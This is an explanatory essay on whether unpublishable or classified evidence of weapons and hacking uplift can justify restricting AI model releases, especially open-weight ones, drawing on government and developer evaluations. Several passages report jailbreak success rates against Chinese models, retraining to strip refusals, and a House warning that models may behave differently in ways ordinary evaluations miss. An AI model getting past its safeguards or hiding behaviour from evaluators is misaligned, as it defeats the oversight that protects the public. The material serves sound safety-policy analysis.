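# Secret and hazardous evidence in the case for restricting AI model releases

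## What is the problem with evidence that cannot be published?

Developers and governments sometimes hold back an artificial intelligence (AI) model because they believe it would help people make weapons or break into computer systems. A *release restriction* is any rule, order or developer's decision that delays, narrows or forbids access to a model. People who want one usually have to show that the danger is real, but their evidence may itself be dangerous. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more infectious is good evidence of a hazard, but it also teaches readers how to do it. Other evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which classify it, so only people with a security clearance may see it. Advocates of restriction then have to ask others to trust them, and critics answer that evidence nobody can examine proves nothing.

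The dispute matters most for models that anyone can download. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, an industry body, was pressing Congress to keep such models available, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

### Open weights and the ways to restrict a release

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access to the model through a website or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

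In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the effects of publishing a model's weights. According to the report, users can retrain the model on new data, and some will do so to remove its refusals. The developer can no longer see what users do and cannot take the weights back. Deleting the weights from a hosting site does not remove existing copies, and the French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Users also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep its records private but also hides misuse.

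The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, gives a similar account in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* but discusses the benefits more. Open models are cheap to run, no provider can change or retire them while customers are using them, and some safety research requires access to the weights. But developers need to control access to a model to monitor its use, filter it and ban abusive users, and they permanently lose that control when they publish the weights.

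NTIA placed a complete ban on public distribution, including hosted use, at the strictest end of the range of restrictions. A milder rule would let the public use a hosted model but keep the weights private. Other options between free release and a ban are licensing before release, structured access (for example, giving the weights only to vetted researchers), and staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and watches for trouble at each one.

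Developers and governments restricted AI models in several ways in 2026. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks to work on safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its newer models (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model by tightening a filter or switching the model off, but the decision to restrict open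 weights has to be made before release, when the least evidence is available.

### Uplift

The usual argument for restriction concerns *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete some dangerous task with a search engine and a textbook, and 12 in 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is the extra 2. A critic told only that 12% of novices succeeded with the model's help learns almost nothing about whether to restrict it.

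NTIA turned this idea into a three-part test of *marginal risk*, and a risk had to pass all three parts. It had to be greater with open weights than with a similar closed model. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. And it had to come from future open models, beyond the risk from those already in circulation, which nobody can withdraw. Under the third part, each capable open release raises the baseline and so lowers the measured uplift of the next. NTIA anticipated this effect and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

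Most published tests measure something easier than uplift. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tested an earlier Z.ai model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model earned 21.4% of the available marks for building working attacks, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. These scores rank the models but don't measure how far a mediocre criminal would get with GLM-5.2 compared with the hacking tools already free on the internet. Measuring that would require testing people with and without the model.

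### Who has to prove what

Lawyers have terms for disputes of this kind, which a quarrel over a rental deposit can illustrate. Suppose a landlord keeps £400 and says that the tenant burned the kitchen worktop. The landlord must first produce evidence, such as a dated photograph or a repair bill, and loses at once without any. The landlord must then persuade the adjudicator. If the adjudicator still cannot decide after looking at everything, the tenant gets the money back. These two duties make up the *burden of proof*. The *standard of proof* is how sure the adjudicator must be. For £400, the landlord's story need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal court that might imprison the tenant would require far more certainty.

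If the landlord shows the photograph only to the adjudicator, the landlord may well have met both duties, but the tenant has no chance to point out that it shows somebody else's kitchen. The process lacks *public justification*, which means giving the people bound by a decision reasons they can examine and dispute. This is fairer, and it also catches mistakes, because the person with the most to lose often knows things the adjudicator does not.

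Nobody has settled who carries the burden of proof for restricting AI models. In the United States, the answer partly depends on whether model weights count as speech, which the constitution protects from most prior licensing. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), regards that as unclear and argues that any licensing scheme should include the protections for speech either way. NTIA addressed the question as a matter of policy and wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", which puts the burden on whoever wants the restriction. The standard of proof is vague, since "significant" could mean anything from a plausible worry to near certainty.

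### The 2024 assessment

NTIA published its report in July 2024, as required by an executive order President Biden had issued in October 2023. The agency received 332 public comments and held two public events. It judged the evidence insufficient to establish either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA was more definite about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, concluding that no model then available, open or closed, offered uplift over what was already on the internet. It also doubted that information was the main obstacle, because an attacker would still need skill and equipment to make the agent, and a chatbot can't supply those.

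Neither side had proved its case, and the burden of proof lay with those who wanted restrictions, so release went on as before. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this. It also expected the evidence to arrive late, since researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA based its verdict largely on public submissions, so readers can infer little from it about what classified material might have shown.

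More than two years later, this still appears to be the last formal US assessment of open weights in general. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did write that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The open weight paradox*), but this was one judgment within an export rule. Published weights fell outside that rule's controls anyway, as the National Law Review explained, and the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. CAISI has since assessed individual models, including GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the British institute, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a long investigation with a second House committee in November, but it comes from Congress and covers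 only Chinese models. The White House's August 2026 technology strategy leaves out open weights altogether, as The Next Web noted in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*.

The 2024 finding is the most recent of its kind, and it is badly out of date. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so their report should be read with some care, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model. These results all concern hacking, and UK AISI warned against inferring anything about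 other capabilities from its tests. Any change since 2024 in the answer to the biological question would therefore have to come from better evidence, public or secret.

### Three claims that are hard to hold together

Most people who come to this subject would accept each of the following.

1. A restriction needs reasons that those bound by it can examine.
2. The best evidence of weapons uplift is often unsafe to show.
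3. Some restrictions may be warranted.

The three claims conflict when the best evidence is unsafe to publish. A restriction then lacks the examinable reasons that the first claim demands, so it looks unwarranted however dangerous the model is. The claims do not flatly contradict each other, because they are qualified by "often" and "may", and a danger can sometimes be demonstrated with material that is safe to publish. How often that is possible is an empirical question. Where it is not possible, at least one of the claims has to be weakened or abandoned.

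Without the first claim, a government can restrict a model on its word alone, and so can a developer who tells the public that a rival's product is too dangerous to allow. Some of those judgments will be wrong. The most likely error is that secret assessors credit the model with providing something any graduate student could have found in a library. Outsiders are well placed to catch this error because uplift is measured against existing tools, and the people who know those tools are mostly outside government. Dropping the first claim also removes the main check on restrictions whose real purpose is commercial or political.

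Dropping the second claim means either publishing the evidence or insisting that publishable evidence is always sufficient. Publication creates an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and it is as irreversible as releasing weights. It could even defeat the restriction, if the public transcript revealed what the restricted model would have supplied. Relying only on harmless evidence avoids this but misses dangers that show up only in the details.

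The firmest defenders of openness might give up the third claim, but then the worst models would be the hardest to restrict, because the more dangerous a model's outputs are, the less of the evidence anyone can publish. If a model's weights had been openly released, the mistake would be permanent. The House Homeland Security Committee cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool running on a Chinese DeepSeek model. It is uncertain how much the model helped, since banks suffered breaches long before language models existed. However, NTIA warned that banning open releases would prevent much of the research that could show whether the ban was needed.

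### The rule, the reasons and the evidence

A government or developer might hide at least three things, and arguments about secrecy go wrong when people treat them as one secret. The *rule* is what the restriction forbids or requires, of whom, by what procedure and above what threshold. The *reasons* for applying it are that the model can do a certain thing, that existing tools cannot, and that no lesser measure would be enough. The *evidence* supports those reasons and consists of the test questions, transcripts, working exploits and intelligence reports.

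A dispute in August 2026 shows the difference between keeping evidence secret and keeping a rule secret. The Trump administration had drawn up a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release, which exempted open-weight models for the time being. Officials previewed the framework to company executives but declined to publish it, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark it tests models on, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

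Rules should probably be public by default. People cannot obey or challenge a rule they have not read, and knowing that a developer must apply for a licence does not help a would-be poisoner. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. There is a better argument for keeping a rule's threshold secret, because a developer who knows it can train a model to score just below it. But a threshold on a secret test has the effect of law, even though the score looks like evidence, and a company that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether the rule covers its model.

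Reasons are the middle case, and the GLM-5.2 assessment gives an idea of how much a government can disclose about them. CAISI kept its hacking-misuse questions private, but it published how many there were (30), what activities they covered, how it chose its methods for getting around refusals, and how often the model complied. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the 30 questions were well chosen. CAISI disclosed less about biology, but it stated that the test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. From this, a reader can tell without seeing the questions that a high score falls well short of proving uplift.

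## Which parts of the evidence are dangerous to publish?

CAISI could publish the number of its hacking questions, and the activities they covered, without helping anyone break into a computer. In most evidence on weapons uplift, probably only a few parts would help an attacker a great deal, and the rest would hardly help at all. Identifying the dangerous parts requires an account of how true information causes harm.

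### Four routes to harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such risks into about thirty kinds, from bomb blueprints to film spoilers. Four matter most for evidence about AI and weapons.

The most obvious way published evidence can cause harm is by supplying a method. Bostrom calls this a *data hazard* and gives as examples a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A transcript in which a model correctly guides someone through a dangerous procedure is also a data hazard.

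Revealing that something is feasible can also do harm, even without any details. Once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb was possible, others had better reason to try. Announcing that a chatbot had helped novices complete a step they used to fail would have a similar but weaker effect, because many people already suspect that chatbots can do this.

An *attention hazard* arises because someone who wants to cause harm has many ways to do it and must search for a good one. A report that names the best shortens the search, even if every fact in it was already public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which nobody supplied a recipe. Japan took the renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and al-Qaeda began its own programme because of American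 concern about bioterrorism.

Evidence can also reveal what defenders know, a form of what Bostrom calls an *enemy hazard*. If a developer publishes the warning signs its monitors look for, an attacker learns which signs to avoid and which the developer has missed.

Secrecy can backfire. An adversary who notices a government hiding something may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it.

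### Judging a hazard in biology

Lewis and colleagues turned the general idea into tests that biologists can use. They ask how much capacity for harm a piece of information adds beyond what is already widely available, which is also how uplift is measured. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down, rather than an experimental result.

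They also ask who is likely to misuse the information. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they have probably found the easy facts already, so publishing those facts does little harm and helps defenders. But when there are many unsophisticated attackers, some may be unable to find even an easy fact on their own. Fears about open-weight models are largely about unsophisticated attackers, so "it's already on the internet" is a weaker reason for publishing a transcript than it may seem.

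A case from 2013 should worry anyone who relies on hidden evidence. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. With the journal's agreement, they published without releasing the genetic sequence, which also shut out most of the research groups that might have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both how unusual the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. Secrecy had protected a false alarm from scrutiny, but correcting it only required giving the strains to other qualified laboratories, not to the public.

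### An imaginary trial

Suppose researchers recruit 200 novices to attempt a task relevant to making a weapon. Half get a search engine and textbooks, and the other half get the model as well. Nine of the 100 without the model succeed, and 21 of the 100 with it, so the uplift is 12 percentage points. Before the study, the researchers had announced that they would treat an uplift of at least 10 points as grounds for restricting the model. The table sorts the parts of their evidence by hazard.

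| Part of the evidence | What an attacker could gain | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The weapon and the route that experts fear most | Low in outline, high in detail |
| Task list | The steps that matter, already picked out | High |
| Prompts | Questions worth asking, and wording that gets past refusals | High |
| Transcripts | The method itself, with a novice's mistakes corrected | Very high |
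| Step where help mattered | Where to concentrate effort, and what to use the model for | High |
| Group sizes | Nothing | Negligible |
| Success rates | A rough idea of feasibility | Low, but higher if broken down by step |
| Error margins | Nothing | Negligible |
| Pass threshold | Nothing about the weapon, though developers could game it | Low |
| Reviewers' names | People to threaten, bribe or recruit | Low for the public, possibly serious for the reviewers |

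Group sizes, success rates, error margins and the threshold are nearly harmless, and a critic can do a lot with them. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{100} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 percentage points. The model probably did help, because the interval excludes zero. But the trial falls well short of showing that the uplift exceeds 10 points, which was the researchers' own condition for a restriction. A critic could make this objection without seeing a single prompt.

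Real trials divide their evidence in much the same way. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to its GPT-4 model. It published the average gains in accuracy on a ten-point scale (0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students) and reported that neither was statistically significant. It also published the score it treated as concerning, which was 8. It withheld the marking schemes and all but one of the five tasks, and redacted parts of a sample answer. This division still looks sensible, although GPT-4 is long out of date.

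*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Publishing a figure that large may attract the attention of people who want to do harm. It also lets sceptics challenge the result, for example by pointing out that only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and that all participants knew whether they had been given a model. Developers can usually name their tests safely as well. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, sorts biology and chemistry tests into public, private dual-use and private high-risk categories, and names tests in all three.

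The statistics can't show whether the task has much to do with making a weapon. The comparison group partly answers the objection that a library would have served just as well, provided its members tried hard and the task was fair. To judge the task, a critic would need the task list, the marking scheme and some transcripts. The most useful single fact would be the step where the model's help mattered, because a virologist could say whether that step is a real obstacle, but an attacker would want to know it for the same reason.

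### Secrecy for other reasons

Governments and developers also withhold evidence that wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. An intelligence report that a group had asked a chatbot for help might contain no technical detail, but publishing it could reveal to the group that someone was reading its messages. US classification rules therefore cover intelligence sources and methods as well as weapons, as the National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* explains.

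Test questions have to stay private for a different reason. Once they are online, developers may sweep them into training data, and later models can then score well from memory. People can also cheat by looking them up. Some participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those tests. This is a good reason to hide even harmless questions, but not the scores or the number of participants.

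Trade secrets are harder to separate from hazards. Assessors can draw out more of a model's capabilities by training it further, giving it tools or finding better prompts, and a developer may not want competitors to learn its techniques. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A developer could honestly cite safety as a reason to withhold such a method while also welcoming the commercial advantage.

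The law can also stop researchers from producing evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or who publish the results, risk unintentionally breaking national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. They often test harmless proxy tasks instead. So when no direct trial is available, outsiders can't assume that one is being kept secret.

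Embarrassment is another motive for withholding evidence. A developer may not want to show how easily its safeguards failed, or how few people it tested. Officials have similar temptations, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) forbids them to classify nuclear information to prevent embarrassment, conceal violations of law or restrain competition. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

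### What developers left out of their biology reports

Ho and Berg looked for signs of these other motives in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They examined eight developers' published biology evaluations and found many too vague to interpret. They accepted that a developer might have a valid safety reason for withholding a marking scheme, for example, but thought information hazards were "unlikely to be the full story" because the developers had also left out details that seemed harmless.

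Ho and Berg's best example comes from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if participants could score above 100%. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores, though publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg also noted that OpenAI's report on its o3 and o4-mini models did not specify whether the people who probed the safeguards on biological questions were experts, which OpenAI could have disclosed without naming anyone.

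They also complained that developers said too little about how they had drawn out their models' capabilities and whether they had tried hard enough. This example is weaker because some of those methods may be hazardous to publish, but a developer could at least state how much effort it had made.

Ho and Berg showed that hazard cannot explain every omission, but they did not establish what explains the rest. They pointed out that developers have an incentive to test lightly or report less danger than they find, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. If developers act on that incentive, the missing details would tend to hide danger, whereas critics of release restrictions usually suspect exaggeration. Carelessness could also explain some omissions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, describes a field with no widely used rules for documenting such tests. Despite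 their complaints, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

### Nuclear information

For nuclear weapons, US law determines much of what an assessor can publish. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called *Restricted Data*. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The government can remove information from the category and has done so for most civilian reactor technology.

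Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. The Energy Department has interpreted Restricted Data as "born classified", meaning it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in producing it. Under this interpretation, a bomb design that a student worked out from library books would be Restricted Data.

The current regulations are a little less automatic. The department presumes that new information within the definition is restricted until its classification director decides. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make a written determination to classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and must announce it publicly, though the announcement need not give details. The director may not classify new information if the need for secrecy is in significant doubt. The rules presume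 that basic science and the approximate explosive power of US nuclear tests are unclassified. Publishing a range of explosive power without the bomb's design is like publishing a trial's success rate without its transcripts.

Once information is restricted, it tends to stay restricted. Ordinary secrets normally become public automatically on a set date or after a set event, but Restricted Data always needs a review first. A leak does not lift the restriction. People with access are not allowed to confirm or correct press reports, because a comment could reveal to an adversary which published claims are accurate. An official who knows that a critic's argument rests on a false technical claim may therefore be unable to say so.

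The restriction can also cover a new combination of public facts. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which drew on public material and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, apply the same reasoning to language models, which are good at combining scattered facts. They suggest that if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open model, its weights might be restricted. For a hosted model, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be restricted. This is an untested extension of the law, and the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts.

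Nuclear assessors can still publish some results. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for suspicious conversations. On hundreds of invented prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic published those figures for the filter, but they don't show how much the models could have helped a bomb-maker.

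Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone could clearly separate the dangerous part of the subject from the rest. The mutations that might help someone make a more dangerous influenza virus are also the ones that health officials need to watch for in birds. So biologists and AI developers mostly have to judge for themselves what to withhold.

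### How long the danger lasts

A newly found flaw in a banking program can be very dangerous, since a single person may be able to exploit it. Once the software company issues a fix and customers install it, the attack no longer works, so an assessor who withholds a working attack can often publish it a few months later. Some danger may remain, because many organisations are slow to install fixes and the same technique may work on other flaws. Even so, secrecy about a particular flaw should usually have an end date, and a government that still wants to hide the evidence years later needs another reason.

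Biological information seldom becomes safe so quickly, because the human immune system can't be patched like software. Publication sometimes speeds up a defence. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about smallpox. Some experts later credited the researchers with prompting work on smallpox drugs. But drugs and vaccines take years to develop, and in the meantime old information can become more dangerous. For example, a virus's published genome becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper to make the virus from its sequence.

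A prompt that gets past a hosted model's refusals is safe to publish once the developer has blocked it. If the model is open-weight, the prompt keeps working on downloaded copies, but publishing it may add little danger because users can remove the refusals themselves.

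## What secret findings on AI and weapons have governments relied on?

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out large biological attacks. He based the warning on a study that Anthropic had not published. Officials have since acted on other findings about AI and weapons that the public could see only in outline. They have published far more detail about Chinese open-weight models, but most of it is about hacking.

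### The unpublished biology study

The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a study that Anthropic had worked on for six months with outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers examined whether AI models could supply it. They found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these results, Amodei told senators there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two or three years unless developers took precautions.

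Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a fuller briefing in private. Anthropic had already briefed some government officials and private research institutes, and he said all of them found the results disquieting. The public did not learn how many people took part in the tests, or how well they would have done without the model. Anthropic could probably have disclosed both without helping an attacker.

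Outsiders could examine part of the forecast. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing power was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. But Amodei gave no figures for how quickly models improved at the dangerous steps as computing power grew, which readers would need to get from these rates to a claim about weapons.

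Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests before release, which Congress did not enact. Anthropic trained its own models to refuse more biological requests and built systems to detect misuse. Amodei also warned that attackers might repurpose open-source models once those became powerful enough. This warning suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company sells closed models. But he was probably not trying to frighten senators, since he described the evidence as "the first, nascent signs of risk".

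The forecast has partly held up. Language models greatly helped the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. But those novices worked on a computer, so the trial doesn't show that AI can supply every missing step in a laboratory.

### A box of test tubes

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes to a demonstration for White House officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The tubes contained ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

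This is weak evidence of uplift because Casagrande was an expert who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. A novice with the same chatbot might have ended up with a useless list, and an expert without the chatbot might have filled the same box using the scientific literature. Only the officials in the room could ask him about this, and the prompts and answers are apparently still secret.

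Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had reportedly tested Anthropic's model, so the Senate and the White House may have heard about much the same research. Two warnings are stronger evidence if they are based on separate studies, but people who hear only the conclusions cannot tell whether they are.

The briefings reportedly influenced the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order treated biology as a major concern. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the order's sections on testing, reporting and federal data single out models that could help someone develop or use biological weapons. The order also dealt with companies that make DNA to order. But it does not cite Casagrande's briefings, and officials had other reasons to worry about biology, so it is uncertain how much difference he made.

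Nine months later, NTIA reported under the same order that it had found no uplift for such weapons. This may be consistent with what officials had seen in private, since Amodei had also described the existing models as unreliable. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at NTIA compared its evidence with the private findings.

The Trump administration revoked the order in 2025. It also cut a White House biosecurity team that had grown to about 30 people, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing the Washington Post. When officials who attended a private briefing leave, their successors may inherit a policy without having seen the evidence for it, which makes the policy easier to discard.

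### Classified nuclear tests

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made classified testing of AI models a standing government task. It required the Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), to develop rapid tests of whether models could worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The testers could use Restricted Data and classified threat information. They had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and the department had to report to the president at least once a year. The memorandum also provided for the secure transfer of open-weight models to the test facilities and called for classified testing of models' hacking ability.

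The memorandum has a classified annex, but most of it is public, so people could read who was to test what, and when, without seeing any test questions. The department's reports to the president appear never to have become public. President Trump later went further by putting a classified threshold for hacking ability into Executive Order 14409.

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Anthropic then built its filter for suspicious nuclear conversations and kept offering the models. NNSA's questions, Claude's answers and the full list of warning signs remain secret, as does any judgment about uplift. Outsiders can't infer that judgment from the filter, because a cautious company might install one even if the tests had found little danger. US law gives NNSA a good reason to hide the questions and answers, but it could probably publish a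 rough judgment, such as whether Claude had ever supplied something that a good physics library would not.

### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese open-weight models. The table lists its evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026.

| Model and date of publication | What CAISI examined | Closest test to weapons uplift |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Hacking tasks, and willingness to answer malicious requests |
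| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Hacking tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | Hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General ability, hacking, security, safeguards | Building attacks, and willingness to answer sensitive biology questions |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), July 2026 | Hacking | Building attacks, and breaking into a simulated company network |

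CAISI described no trial that compared people with and without any of these models, so it did not publish a measurement of weapons uplift. Some of its results could be mistaken for one. In the first evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting past refusals, compared with 8% for American models. This shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, but not that the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere.

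UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours to break into. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessors concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws that CAISI had also used to test GLM-5.2, while the leading models did so on about 20.

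In late 2026 the US government was still working out how to measure uplift. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, says it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating it. Some agency may already have run secret uplift trials on Chinese models, but nothing CAISI has published depends on them.

Critics of CAISI have some reason to suspect bias. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, welcomed the first evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An agency under pressure to agree might understate what Chinese models can do, which would make them look less dangerous. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which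 is a good answer to the charge that it picked unflattering ones. Two of those tests were not public, but DeepSeek also did badly on a public set of hacking problems, scoring 32% against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the problems, so that comparison is slightly uncertain.

The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep got higher results than CAISI, rating GLM-5.2 equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI had mainly tested whether models could exploit flaws, so both results may be right. At least one tester complained that Kimi K3 needs to generate an unusual amount of text to do its best work and had probably hit the assessors' limit. UK AISI has acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly.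 If these critics are right, the published evaluations understate the danger.

### What the House chairs could show

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an investigation into where the models came from, how developers trained them and whether they had copied American ones. The chairs read company documents, held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings. Their report has a classified annex.

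There is good public evidence for their claim that American companies widely use the models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reports that Airbnb told the investigators Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of them. The public can't inspect all the company records, but the chairs named the companies, which could object if the figures were wrong.

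The claims about hacking also rest mostly on public evidence. The chairs cited published tests of GLM-5.3 by CAISI and Anthropic. However, the House Homeland Security Committee's foreword attributes the comparison with Mythos Preview only to "an American frontier AI developer", so readers may not realise that it came from a competitor. The chairs also wrote that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, a claim that any laboratory with suitable hardware can check.

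Outsiders can check less of the claim that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to harvest the outputs of American models. The chairs relied on federal investigations, and three security agencies had published a joint advisory in September. The accusation is therefore public, but the investigators and the American developers presumably still hold the account records that would show who was responsible.

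The chairs also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. This is hard to refute with public tests, because a test that missed the problem would also give a clean result. People without a clearance can't tell whether the classified annex contains an actual example or only the sources behind what the chairs had already said in public.

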